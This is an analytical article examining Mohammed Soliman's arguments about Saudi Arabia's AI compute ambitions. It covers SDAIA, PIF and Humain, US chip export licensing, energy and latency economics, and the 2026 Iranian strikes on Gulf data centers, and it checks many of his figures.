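# Mohammed Soliman on Saudi Arabia's AI strategy, SDAIA and Humain

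## Who is Mohammed Soliman, and how does he describe the Saudi plan?

Mohammed Soliman is a policy analyst in Washington who writes about technology and geopolitics in the Gulf. Since 2024 he has argued that Saudi Arabia can use its energy, state investment money and location to build a new export business selling computing power for artificial intelligence (AI), and that the United States should supply the chips. The Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA) leads national AI policy. The Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, pays for the plan, and Humain, an AI company that PIF founded in May 2025, builds the data centers.

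Soliman studied engineering at the Egyptian Aviation Academy, started work in Cairo as an engineer and consultant, and then took a master's degree in foreign service at Georgetown University, according to his Middle East Institute biography. He is now a senior fellow at the institute, a Washington think tank, and a director at McLarty Associates, a global advisory firm, where he advises on technology, AI, finance and energy. In October 2024 he was in the firm's Middle East and North Africa practice, but by September 2026, when the Fortune reporter Hancock quoted him in *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* (2026), he was its director of AI and compute infrastructure. His biography does not name the firm's clients, so readers cannot tell whether any of them has a stake in the projects he writes about.

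Polity Press published his book, *West Asia: A New American Grand Strategy in the Middle East*, in early 2026. In it he treats the lands from the Mediterranean to the Indo-Pacific as one region and wants Washington to build a coalition there around technology. *Reverse Engineering the New Middle East*, a 2026 review in American Affairs, quotes "Compute, not Crude" as his formula for the new relationship between the United States and the Gulf.

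Soliman made most of his case on Saudi AI in seven shorter texts:

- October 2024: *Beyond oil* (2024) is about an agreement between Google and PIF for an AI hub near Dammam, with PIF funding the data center and Google operating it.
- May 2025: *Realigning US-Saudi relations for the AI era* (2025) is a call for an AI agreement between the two governments in place of American caps on chip sales.
- June 2025: *Saudi Arabia’s AI ambition, and what it means for the United States* (2025) covers the launch of Humain and the deals around President Trump's visit to Riyadh.
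- December 2025: *From Crude to Compute* (2025) is a long report proposing that the six states of the Gulf Cooperation Council, or GCC (Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates), link their computing capacity.
- March 2026: *AI, the Gulf, and the US* (2026) is a primer with country profiles and a glossary. The Middle East Institute put it online on February 26, two days before the United States and Israel attacked Iran.
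- May 2026: *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* (2026) contains his argument that Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers in the Emirates and Bahrain left the case for Gulf AI intact.
- July 2026: *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf’s AI Ambitions* (2026), written for Foreign Policy, is his answer to those who want AI work moved out of the Gulf.

The December 2025 and March 2026 reports, the two longest texts on the list, acknowledge support from the General Catalyst Institute without giving a sum. The institute is the policy arm of General Catalyst, an American venture capital firm that invests in technology. When General Catalyst set up the institute, it described "shaping public policy" as part of the mission. It says the institute offers the companies it invests in advocacy, market access and help with regulation, and it lists the December report as a partnership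 within the institute's own policy work.

Gulf governments provide a much larger share of the think tank's general budget. The Middle East Institute's *2024 Contributors* (2025) lists the embassy of the United Arab Emirates as the largest donor, with $1,775,000, followed by Qatar's embassy with $770,000. Saudi donors gave far less. Aramco Americas, an arm of the state oil company, gave $200,000, the Saudi embassy $50,000 and the mining company Ma'aden $25,000. G42, the Abu Dhabi company that Soliman calls the Emirates' "sovereign AI champion", gave $25,000. Adding the embassies of Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman brings the Gulf total to $2.9 million, about a third of the $8.7 million in revenue and support for 2024 reported in the institute's *Financial Statements and Independent Auditor's Report* (2026).

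The Middle East Institute's *2025 Contributors* (2025) lists $1,312,500 from the Emirati embassy, $1,000,000 from the Qatari embassy, and nothing from the Saudi government or Aramco for the first nine months of 2025. The institute says that its publications represent only the views of its scholars, and nothing in these records connects a gift to anything Soliman wrote. If the money influenced him at all, it more likely affected how he treats the Emirates than how he treats Saudi Arabia.

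### Compute, the AI stack and export controls

Soliman's writing centers on "compute", meaning computing power for AI. In the primer's glossary, Soliman defines it as the combination of advanced chips, very large data centers and large-scale energy. The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform huge numbers of calculations in parallel, and the data centers are the buildings that house them. The industry measures a data center by the electrical power it can draw, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW), where 1 GW is 1,000 MW. Soliman writes that a 50 MW site may serve local businesses, a 500 MW campus could anchor cloud services for a region, and a 5 GW cluster "begins to resemble strategic infrastructure".

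AI uses this power for training, which builds a model from data, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests. Soliman explains that training takes an enormous burst of computing, while inference continues for as long as people use the model. A country selling compute can therefore target the few AI developers with models to train, or the much larger number of businesses and governments that want to run one.

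Compute is only part of what he calls the AI stack, which is everything AI depends on: hardware, models, data, energy and cooling, talent, regulation and industrial capability. He took the term from India Stack, a set of Indian public systems for digital identity, payments and data sharing. He also speaks of an American stack and a Chinese stack, by which he means something closer to a set of suppliers and standards that a country joins. The layers matter to his argument because a gap in one can waste the money spent on the others. In the December report, Soliman grants that the Gulf still has to secure advanced chips, build the data centers and train enough skilled people. He compares data centers without talent or customers to China's "ghost cities", districts that stood empty for years after construction.

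Soliman is less consistent about whether compute is scarce. In the primer's glossary, he calls it "hierarchical and scarce" and says this is why owning it brings power. Later in the same text, he writes that compute is "not a scarce, singular asset in the way oil infrastructure once was", because operators can copy data and shift work between sites. The two statements can be reconciled, since few countries can build large data centers but an owner of many can withstand the loss of one. Still, he describes compute as scarce when explaining why the Gulf should want it, and as abundant when explaining why an attack on it would do limited harm.

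Chips are the layer that Riyadh cannot supply for itself. The best ones are American designs, and US export controls require sellers to get a government license before shipping advanced AI chips to certain countries. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies had free access. Saudi Arabia was in the second tier with most other countries, including India, Israel and the Emirates, and faced licensing and caps on quantity. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were in the third tier and could buy almost nothing. Soliman wanted Washington to replace the tiers with binding agreements with individual governments. Saudi Arabia would accept strict controls on who used the chips and get more of them in return. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, the month his article appeared,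 but the licensing system remained in place.

Throughout, Soliman treats AI as infrastructure and a source of state power. The American Affairs reviewer calls this "an engineer's preferred approach", one that treats the technology as an extension of the power lines and data centers that support it. In the primer, Soliman gives the dangers of AI one short paragraph, which mentions social, economic, security and environmental concerns.

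### Vision 2030 and SDAIA

Soliman starts with Vision 2030, the plan Saudi Arabia launched in 2016 to make its economy less dependent on oil. He writes that oil has historically accounted for more than 40% of GDP and 80% of export revenue. In his reading, Riyadh wants to replace oil by becoming the main supplier of "compute-as-a-service" to emerging markets in Africa and Asia. It would own the data centers and rent out their capacity to customers who cannot build their own. The primer's timeline runs from SDAIA's founding in 2019 to the Google agreement in 2024 and Humain in 2025.

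Soliman says very little about SDAIA itself. The primer has a sentence on its founding, and his May 2025 article adds that it developed a National Strategy for Data and AI to place the kingdom "among the top nations in AI by 2030". SDAIA set more exact targets when it launched the strategy in October 2020: a place among the top 15 countries in AI by 2030, more than 20,000 data and AI specialists, more than 300 start-ups and about 75 billion riyals ($20 billion) of investment. The primer reproduces an index of government readiness for AI by the consultancy Oxford Insights, in which Saudi Arabia rose from 22nd for 2024 to 15th for 2025. By that measure the ranking target already looks within reach, but government readiness is narrower than standing in AI as a whole, and some of the rise may come from a change in Oxford Insights' scoring method between the two editions.

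SDAIA's commercial importance warrants more attention than Soliman gives it. The authority also enforces the kingdom's personal data law, and regulation will create some of the customers for Saudi compute. An August 2026 study of the Saudi market by the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, summarized by Hancock, names three forces behind demand for Saudi data centers. One is a rule that public bodies should use cloud services first, backed by data sovereignty and data protection law.

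SDAIA has built AI as well as regulating it, but Soliman mistakenly credits some of its work to Humain. His primer says that the crown prince established Humain in May 2025 and that the company "then developed its own Arabic LLM, ALLaM". An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots. *ALLaM: Large Language Models for Arabic and English*, a paper by a team at SDAIA's National Center for AI, had already described the model in July 2024, ten months before Humain existed. The team trained one version from scratch and built others on Llama 2, a model that the American company Meta had released for anyone to use. Humain inherited ALLaM, developed it further and put it into a chatbot, HUMAIN Chat, which came out in August 2025. Semafor's *PIF’s AI unit has already sold out its data center capacity* describes the chatbot as the company's first consumer product. Soliman's account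 makes SDAIA look like an office that only writes strategies.

### PIF and the money

PIF holds more than $900 billion in assets. Soliman cites several large figures to show how much of its money is going into technology, but most of them need closer scrutiny.

In June 2025 Soliman wrote that PIF "has already allocated more than $40 billion to AI-related ventures", including Humain. He does not break the sum down, and "allocated" is best read as "planned". The figure matches a plan that the New York Times had reported in March 2024, when PIF was discussing a fund of about $40 billion for AI investments with the American venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. Humain was less than a month old when Soliman wrote, and the spending made public since then is much smaller. For example, Humain invested $3 billion in Elon Musk's company xAI in February 2026, according to Arab News' *HUMAIN* page.

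Soliman made the same kind of slip a month earlier, in the May 2025 article, when he said that PIF had invested over $37.8 billion in gaming through its subsidiary Savvy Games Group. That figure was the size of the 142 billion riyal program Savvy announced in 2022. The one purchase he names, the American mobile game developer Scopely, cost $4.9 billion.

His figure for PIF's American shareholdings has a firmer basis, since it comes from a filing with the US securities regulator. The shares were worth $26.7 billion in the third quarter of 2024, up from $20.7 billion in the quarter before. He presents this as evidence of the kingdom's role in "the global AI ecosystem", but his examples are Lucid (electric cars), Uber (ride-hailing) and Electronic Arts (video games), and he concedes in the next paragraph that PIF's investments "extend beyond AI". The increase is also weak evidence because such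 filings give the shares' market value, which can rise even if the fund buys nothing. Soliman himself had reported in October 2024 that PIF planned to cut its overseas investments in favor of the domestic economy.

The last figure comes from LEAP 2025, a technology conference in Riyadh that February, where Saudi Arabia announced over $14.9 billion in what Soliman calls AI investments. The item he describes in detail is a $1.5 billion Saudi commitment to Groq, an American chip start-up, to expand an inference data center in Dammam with Aramco Digital, part of the state oil company. The total also included $2 billion for a manufacturing and technology center by the Chinese computer maker Lenovo and Alat, a PIF company, and $500 million from the American software firm Salesforce. It combined Saudi and foreign pledges for purposes ranging from chips to factories. Hancock cites later official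 Saudi data with an almost identical figure, $14.98 billion of investment in data centers and digital infrastructure. That figure measures something different, so its closeness to the LEAP total does not show that the pledged projects were built.

PIF's role has also begun to change. By September 2026, Humain was preparing to sell shares to the public and looking for outside investors for a $2.5 billion data center fund. Kurt Davis Jr., an adviser at Alvarez & Marsal, told Hancock that PIF had been "explicit that portfolio companies must reduce their draw on the sovereign". His firm estimates that Saudi Arabia's AI and cloud expansion will need up to $42 billion by 2030 if the kingdom builds about half of the capacity it has announced. The firm expects $32 billion of that to be debt.

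## Why does he think Saudi Arabia can become a seller of computing power?

Soliman thinks Saudi Arabia's cheap energy, large sovereign wealth fund and position between Asia, Africa and Europe equip it to supply the computing power that Riyadh wants to sell to Africa and Asia. AI needs huge amounts of electricity, investors who can pay for data centers long before the centers earn anything, and sites reasonably close to users. In June 2025 he called the kingdom's role as a supplier a "backend" for AI, meaning the machinery that runs a service out of its users' sight.

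Saudi Arabia is starting from a small base. In May 2025 Soliman put the number of Saudi data centers at 33, with 42 more in development that would add about 2.2 GW. He calls this nearly a sevenfold increase, which implies that the existing sites had only 0.3 to 0.4 GW in total. The new ones would average about 50 MW, the size he associates with local business customers. By December he counted 36 existing sites, compared with 34 in the Emirates and 11 in Qatar, but the number of sites is a poor measure of computing capacity.

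### Energy and capital

Soliman's main reason is energy. Industrial power in Saudi Arabia and the Emirates costs five to six cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh), roughly half the American rate, according to the energy news site Latitude Media. A 1 GW data center running at full power all year uses 8.76 billion kWh. If each kWh costs 5 cents less than elsewhere, an illustrative figure, the owner saves about $440 million a year.

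The yearly saving is only 0.9-1.5% of the site's capital cost, which Soliman puts at $30-50 billion per gigawatt. Over five years, a plausible working life for AI chips, the saving adds up to 4-7%. A modest difference in chip prices or loan interest rates could cancel the benefit of cheap power.

Speed is probably worth more than cheap electricity. If $30 billion of equipment wears out in five years, each year spent waiting for a power connection wastes $6 billion, more than ten times the yearly saving on electricity. *If Compute is the New Oil*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS shortly before the war, describes American permitting rules and crowded grids as pressure to put computing abroad. Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy counts the ability to site and build power plants quickly as a key advantage of the Emirates. In his primer, Soliman likewise calls the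 Gulf the most viable region for turning chips into working capacity fast. But he gives no figure for how long a Saudi site waits for power, and the Columbia evidence concerns Abu Dhabi's gas supply.

He also assumes too readily that abundant fuel means abundant electricity. In the December report, Soliman cites the GCC's 32.6% of world crude reserves and 21.4% of gas reserves as signs of abundant energy, but data centers also need power stations and transmission lines. The six GCC states generated about 756 TWh in 2023. Running 8-10 GW of data centers around the clock would take 70-88 TWh, or 9-12% of that, so the region would have to build much of the extra generating capacity. Soliman wants the states to expand the grid that connects them and use it to share power for AI, but it can carry at most 1.2 GW and serves mainly as emergency backup.

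Soliman says that "no other class of investor" is writing checks of $30-50 billion for a single gigawatt. That is an overstatement, since American technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI infrastructure. His argument that a sovereign fund can wait decades for a return is stronger. But at his price, the 2.2 GW in development would cost $66-110 billion if all of it housed AI chips. That is a lot for PIF to fund, and it now wants its companies to raise more money from outsiders.

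### Is the constraint energy or chips?

In the primer, Soliman writes that "the true constraint on AI will not be chips — it will be energy". Less than three months earlier, in the December report, he had described chips as "a de facto cap on global scaling". He warned that without more factories, every chip sent to the Gulf could mean one fewer for Europe or another ally. He expected the Gulf to stay in the "single-digit-million-chip range" for several years and said its share of new capacity would depend on American export approvals.

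Both statements can be true of different countries. American companies can buy chips but struggle to find power for them, while Gulf states can find the power but need permission to buy the chips. The December report makes roughly this point when it sets out what each side would gain from a partnership. But the supply of chips is what limits Saudi Arabia as a seller. More power stations would not let it sell more AI computing until Washington approved more chips, so the primer's slogan describes an American problem. Soliman suggests that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC might one day open a plant in the Gulf. That would ease the global chip shortage, but it would take years and Saudi Arabia would still need American consent.

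### How much does distance matter?

Soliman's case for location rests on latency, the delay between a user's request and the system's response. He gives a round trip of 25-40 milliseconds (ms) between the Gulf and users in South Asia, against 150-200 ms from the American East Coast. These figures are consistent with the speed of light in optical fiber, about 200,000 km a second. He puts Mumbai 2,000 km from the Gulf, so a round trip takes at least 20 ms. From Virginia, 13,000 km away, it takes at least 130 ms. The rest of the delay comes from network equipment and from cables that do not run straight. His 2,000 km figure fits Dubai better than Riyadh, which is about 2,800 km from Mumbai and so has a minimum round trip of 28 ms.

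Users would notice the delay only in some applications. A tenth of a second or more is audible in a spoken conversation with an AI, and it matters for live translation, online games and the remote control of machines. A written chatbot takes seconds to compose an answer, so the same delay at the start makes little difference. Model training, overnight document processing and hour-long coding agent tasks can run almost anywhere. Proximity therefore matters for only part of inference, although Soliman writes that "proximity becomes everything" as AI shifts from training to inference.

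The comparison with Virginia also favors Saudi Arabia because it leaves out closer rivals. A data center in Mumbai can serve Indian users faster than one in Riyadh. The Washington think tank AGSI reports that India received inquiries for up to 500 MW of data center capacity within a couple of weeks of the Iranian strikes. Soliman says that neither Virginia nor Frankfurt can serve the eastern Mediterranean fast enough for inference without a regional site. But Frankfurt is about 2,900 km from Cairo, and the minimum round trip of 29 ms is within the range he praises for the Gulf. East Africa is a better example of a market that Saudi Arabia could serve faster than Europe, because Nairobi is about 3,000 km from Riyadh and 6,300 km from Frankfurt.

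A short distance also helps only while the cables work. In 2024 four undersea cables in the Red Sea were cut, which CSIS estimates affected about a quarter of internet traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East.

### Water, skills and customers

Data centers in hot countries often use water for cooling. Saudi sites used 15 billion liters in a year, according to the primer. In it, Soliman lists recycling, coolants piped directly to the chips and more desalination as remedies. If water use grew in line with the planned capacity, the new sites would need about another 105 billion liters a year. Modern desalination takes 3-4 kWh per thousand liters, so producing all of that from seawater would use about 2% as much electricity as the new data centers. The water demand therefore looks manageable, though the kingdom would have to build the plants in time.

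Skills are harder to buy quickly. In the December report, Soliman proposes teaching AI from primary school onward and recruiting from Egypt, Jordan, Syria and Iraq. He uses the comparison with "ghost cities" to warn of "stranded assets", investments that never earn back their cost for lack of skills or customers. Renting out computing takes fewer researchers than developing models, so a lack of customers is the more serious worry for the backend plan. Soliman says that demand from East Africa to South Asia is growing faster than anyone can build, but he gives no orders, prices or customer numbers as evidence. His figure of more than 1.5 billion people in the surrounding markets is a count of population, and many of them live in countries with little money to spend on AI.

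The primer also gives two very different figures for how much the Gulf will build. Soliman says that Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Qatar are planning 8-10 GW of AI capacity, but he also cites a forecast that data center capacity in all six GCC states will triple to 3.3 GW by 2030. The two figures do not strictly conflict, because the larger one includes projects with no firm date. On this forecast, though, only about a third of the planned total would exist by 2030.

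The forecast is also a problem for his view of the Gulf as the third great center of computing. He expects the world to add 200-300 GW of AI capacity in five years, and tripling to 3.3 GW would add about 2.2 GW, or around 1% of that. In December he estimated that the GCC could take 5-10% of new AI chips over the next decade, which would require growth to accelerate very steeply after 2030.

### The strikes of 2026

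On March 1, 2026, the day after the war began, Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centers in the Gulf. Amazon said drones "directly struck" two sites in the Emirates and another landed near a third in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). The attack damaged buildings and power supplies, and water from fire suppression made the damage worse. Soliman correctly counted three sites in July, but in May he had written of only two, in the Emirates and Bahrain.

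The strikes were an early test of Soliman's claim, published in the primer three days before, that AI systems are "more recoverable and redistributable than oil infrastructure". Much of the work did move to other sites. Amazon reported that many customers were already running their applications from other parts of the world. Winston Ma noted in an optimistic column for Semafor that the drones had affected only three of the Gulf's 233 data centers.

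The sites recovered slowly. At the end of April, Amazon was still "unable to reliably support customer applications" in its Emirati region and expected repairs to take several months, according to Developing Telecoms' *AWS says restoring UAE and Bahrain cloud regions will ‘take several months’*. Amazon divides that region into three separate zones so that customers can keep operating if one fails, but the drones had hit two. Iran attacked the Bahrain site again on July 21, according to Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026). In mid-September, Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) described the Emirati and Bahraini data centers as still offline. By comparison, Aramco restored output within weeks after drones disrupted nearly half of Saudi oil production in 2019.

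Soliman's claim therefore holds for the customer but not for the seller. A bank that moves its systems to Europe keeps working, but the Gulf operator loses the business and still has to repair its damaged building. Buyers also depend less on Saudi Arabia as computing becomes easier to move.

When cloud companies told customers to move their data elsewhere, some could not. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War*, Gulf governments found that their own data localization laws required sensitive public data to stay inside the country. The article doesn't name a ministry that this happened to, but the conflict between the companies' advice and the laws is real. It matters in Riyadh because such laws also create much of the demand for Saudi data centers. A second site inside the kingdom would satisfy the law, though the same war could reach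 both sites.

In May, Soliman answered that capital, energy and geography had not changed. He granted that strikes on Gulf power stations would be "a different order of risk" but said they had not happened on a wide scale. He also pointed out that the Canadian investment firm Brookfield was going ahead with its $20 billion data center partnership in Qatar. Responsible Statecraft, however, reports that the British developer Pure DC paused investment decisions in the region, that insurance has become much more expensive and that investors want higher returns.

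Soliman told the German broadcaster DW, "The political risk profile has changed, but the fundamentals haven't changed". But political risk is hard to separate from the fundamentals when a data center costs $30-50 billion per gigawatt. If investors ask for one extra percentage point of return because of that risk, the owner pays $300-500 million more a year per gigawatt, about as much as cheap electricity saves.

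### Can the Gulf defend its data centers?

Soliman concludes that defending AI data centers is "eminently feasible at present", based on the record of the Gulf's air defenses. By May 6, Iran had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones, of which 150 missiles and 253 drones got through.

Stopping about 95% of drones is much less reassuring when a single site is under deliberate attack. If each drone has a 5% chance of getting through, independently of the others, then 20 drones sent at one data center have about a 64% chance of at least one hit. With 45 drones, the chance is 90%. To keep the risk from a 20-drone attack below 10%, the defenders would have to stop about 99.5% of drones. The actual risk could be lower at a site with its own defenses, or higher if a large attack overwhelmed them. One hit wouldn't necessarily destroy a data center, but the damage in March shows that even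 a few hits can keep one out of service for a long time.

Soliman seems to see the problem, since he wants governments to spread capacity over many sites, in stronger buildings with spare power and cooling. He says they could either put dedicated air defenses around clusters of data centers or rely on the national systems that already protect cities and bases. He notes that defending a few points is usually cheaper than defending a whole country. Philip Wray of the insurer MSIG USA is less hopeful about strengthening the buildings. According to Egypt Independent, he regards them as giant warehouses full of expensive equipment.

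The Emirates are already moving in the direction he recommends. Officials there will probably replace most of a planned 5 GW campus with a network of sites around the country, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times based on six unnamed people. Officials are also considering interceptors, jamming equipment and underground halls. G42, which leads the project, says work is progressing as planned. Dispersal suits inference better than training the largest models, because operators can divide inference among many sites, while training works best with huge numbers of chips close together. Dispersal also gives up some of the savings of building everything in one place.

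In his July article, Soliman took Ukraine as the model for keeping digital infrastructure running in wartime. According to Foreign Policy's summary, relayed by Libnanews (2026), the Gulf should mirror Kyiv's response to Russian threats. One of Kyiv's most important steps was to change its law in February 2022, days before the full-scale invasion, so that government data could be moved to servers abroad. Gulf states could protect their records the same way, but this would move some of their computing out of the region.

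The war also changed what he asks of Washington. In the primer, Soliman had argued that one advantage of compute was that the United States could benefit from it "without needing to defend it the way it once defended energy infrastructure". By May, he was calling for defense arrangements, possibly with the United States, that would give data centers the same priority as energy facilities. CSIS had predicted before the war that dependence on Gulf computing would tie Washington more tightly to the region. But American involvement can also make data centers targets. Egypt Independent reports that after the July attack, Iran said it had struck Amazon again because the company provides cloud services to American military intelligence. A Saudi data center full of American chips and run with an American partner could be attacked too.

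## What does he say about Humain and its American chip deals?

PIF launched Humain on May 12, 2025, the day before President Trump landed in Riyadh. Three weeks later, Soliman described the launch as "explicitly timed to coincide" with the visit and treated it as a turning point. For decades, the United States had protected Saudi Arabia while the kingdom kept supplying oil. He saw this "oil-for-security" alliance giving way to a partnership built on AI, in which American companies supply the technology and Gulf money flows back into the American technology industry. One of his examples was DataVolt, a Saudi developer that had pledged $20 billion for data centers in the United States.

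The timing fits his reading, since Humain needed American chips and the president could approve them. But security remained central to the relationship. On the same trip, the White House announced almost $142 billion in arms sales, far more than the stated value of Humain's deals. By March 2026, Soliman had softened the claim, writing that oil-for-security "is being joined by" a partnership in compute.

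### The deals of 2025

Soliman calls Humain's agreement with Qualcomm, an American company best known for phone chips, "one of the most important outcomes" of the Saudi turn to AI. The two companies agreed to develop data centers together, build a chip design center and make the ALLaM language model work on devices with Qualcomm chips. He values the ALLaM work because it could spread Saudi-made Arabic AI abroad. But he doesn't give the deal's value or capacity, and the companies had signed only a memorandum of understanding. In October 2025, Qualcomm said that Humain aimed to install 200 MW of Qualcomm's AI systems, starting in 2026.

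The Nvidia deal was larger. According to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026), Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, planned up to 500 MW of data centers with Humain over five years, starting with 18,000 of its GB300 chips. Soliman reports the 500 MW but doesn't say that this was a maximum or that the plan covered five years. In November 2025 Humain announced a bigger plan, for up to 600,000 Nvidia GPUs or related systems in Saudi Arabia and the United States within three years.

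Soliman also writes that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, "is investing over $5 billion" in an "AI Zone", a group of Saudi data centers for training and running AI. But AWS and Humain had announced this sum as a joint investment. According to Combs (2026), in *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco*, it was in addition to $5.3 billion that AWS had committed in 2024 to an ordinary Saudi cloud service due to launch in 2026.

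The $1.5 billion Groq deal was with Aramco Digital and came before Humain existed. Soliman expected it to produce the world's largest data center for inference. Groq designed its own inference chips, so the deal also gave the kingdom an alternative to Nvidia. That alternative became less valuable in December 2025, when Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its founder.

Soliman says almost nothing about AMD, Nvidia's main American rival. His December report names AMD as one of two companies that dominate AI chips but leaves it out of the list of Humain's partners. The omission is odd because the AMD deal was as large as Nvidia's. In May 2025, AMD and Humain announced that they would invest up to $10 billion in Saudi Arabia and the United States, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Saudi PIF unit to set up $10bn AI Infrastructure powerhouse*. AMD said the investment would provide 500 MW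 of capacity over five years.

In November, AMD followed this with a joint venture with Humain and Cisco, an American maker of network equipment (AMD, 2025). The partners planned a first phase of 100 MW and up to 1 GW by 2030, according to Saudi Gulf Projects' *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN to Form Joint Venture* (2025). A second supplier helps Humain bargain with Nvidia, but Humain still needs Washington's approval because AMD's advanced chips also require export licenses.

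### How far does the American license go?

The first large license came during the crown prince's visit to Washington in November 2025. The US Commerce Department allowed Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips, provided it met security and reporting requirements. G42 received the same allowance.

Those chips would fill only a small part of the data centers that Humain plans. An Nvidia rack of 72 GB300s draws roughly 130-140 kilowatts (kW), or 1.8-1.9 kW per chip. Humain expects to run about 6,000 chips of the same generation on 14 MW, or 2.3 kW each. At these rates, 35,000 chips would use 63-82 MW. Humain's target for 2030 was 1.9 GW, so the licensed chips would use 3-4% of that, and about 1% of the 6.6 GW that Humain wants by 2034.

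Humain would need at least 23 licenses of this size to fill 1.9 GW with GB300s. Washington can issue more licenses, and American tenants could bring chips under their own. The target has since grown to 3 GW by 2030, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026).

### What has Humain built?

Saudi data centers of all kinds had a capacity of 467 MW in early 2026, up from 68 MW in 2021, according to official figures cited by Hancock. Humain said in September that the war had not delayed its plans. Its main projects had reached very different stages by November 2026:

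- **AMD and Cisco:** AMD (2026) announced in August that Humain was selling computing from its first AMD cluster. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, called it the company's largest inference cluster outside the United States, Middle East AI News reported. The partners plan up to 250 MW more from 2027.
- **Nvidia:** In October, Humain announced up to 84 MW of new capacity. The first 14 MW was due to start arriving by the end of the year. The other 70 MW, using Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips, should follow in mid-2027 if the parties reach final agreements.
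- **Oxagon:** Humain and DataVolt have begun building the first 100 MW of a 1.5 GW campus on the Red Sea coast, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026).
- **Riyadh:** Humain is seeking a contractor for a 100 MW data center that it could later double in size. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) puts the contract at about $1 billion.
- **xAI:** In November 2025 Humain and xAI announced a 500 MW data center in the kingdom. Filling it with GB300s would take more than 200,000 chips, about six times the number in that month's license.

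The AMD cluster is real progress, but it is small. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, expected to deploy 13,000 AMD chips in 2026, according to MENA Startup Digest's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN Bring Largest AMD Inference Cluster Outside US Online*. Each chip draws up to 1.4 kW, so they would use about 18 MW, or perhaps 25 MW with cooling and other equipment. That is about a quarter of the joint venture's planned first phase. Adding the first 14 MW from Nvidia brings the total to about 40 MW, or 2% of the 1.9 GW target. Humain may have other capacity in use, but it would take a great deal to raise that percentage much.

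The Vera Rubin chips may also require another license. Humain plans to install about 21,000 of them, and each has more than twice the performance of a GB300. If the Commerce Department counts chips by performance, these alone would exceed the allowance of 35,000.

### Who are the customers?

Humain's customers so far look different from the African and Asian businesses in Soliman's account. Of the 84 MW in the October plan, 50 MW is for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). In October, Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) reported that Nebius, a Dutch company that rents computing to AI developers, is the first customer for Humain's campus at Neom, the development zone that includes Oxagon.

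Humain also invests in companies that may become its customers. Besides investing $3 billion in xAI, it led a $900 million funding round for Luma AI, an American developer of video models, when the two companies announced a 2 GW computing cluster in Saudi Arabia, which is larger than Humain's original target for 2030. Amin also plans a venture fund of $10 billion or more that will back only companies that agree to use Saudi data centers or employ staff in the kingdom. These investments may bring in business, but that business would be weak evidence of demand because Humain is helping to fund the customers.

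### Where will the money come from?

In November 2026 the state's National Infrastructure Fund agreed to lend Humain up to $667 million. About $293 million is for GPUs that would use 25 MW, and $373 million is for substations and power lines that could serve 1 GW, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). Building the grid first makes sense because substations last much longer than AI chips.

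Aramco had recently bought 49% of Humain, leaving PIF with 51%. Arab News reported that the deal brought in 9.9 billion riyals ($2.6 billion) in contributions for future investment. With the loans and the planned $2.5 billion data center fund, the total is about $5.8 billion. At Soliman's price of $30-50 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for 0.12-0.19 GW, or 6-10% of the 1.9 GW target. Further borrowing and tenants who buy their own chips would raise that share.

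Humain has not set a date or size for its planned share sale, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026). Amin said in 2025 that he wanted to list the company in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029. On that schedule, investors would be buying shares before Humain had incurred most of its construction costs.

### His plan for export controls

A week before Humain's launch, Soliman proposed scrapping the AI Diffusion Rule's three tiers. He thought the rule wrongly assumed China would stay far behind, when Huawei was about to test a new AI processor and was combining several components in one package to improve performance. He also expected the rule's caps to drive buyers from American companies to Huawei and Alibaba Cloud, which could offer complete AI systems without American conditions.

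The binding agreement he wanted instead would be part of a single global licensing system. Saudi Arabia would have to control the re-export of chips, verify who used them and share oversight of the data centers with the United States. It would get access to American AI models as well as chips. He took the assurances in Microsoft's 2024 deal with G42 as his template.

Washington already had a similar arrangement for individual companies. In 2024 the Commerce Department opened its Validated End User program to foreign data centers, which could get chips more easily if they met security standards, the AI newsletter Transformer reported. Soliman's plan would also make the Saudi government responsible, and a government has powers to police re-exports that a company lacks. But he doesn't say how many chips Saudi Arabia would get, who would inspect the sites or what would happen if the Saudi government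 broke the terms.

Soliman got part of what he wanted. Washington dropped the tiers, and in November 2025 the American and Saudi governments signed a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership. The White House said this would give the kingdom access to American systems while protecting the technology from foreign influence. But the partnership was a memorandum of understanding rather than the binding agreement he had proposed, and Washington kept approving chip sales through separate licenses.

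In his December report, Soliman asks for less in return. He wants the United States to name all six GCC states "trusted AI allies" and warns that overly strict export controls would cause needless delays. He lists conditions on end users, staff and the location of equipment for faster approval of Gulf investments in the United States, but offers no comparable list for the chips themselves.

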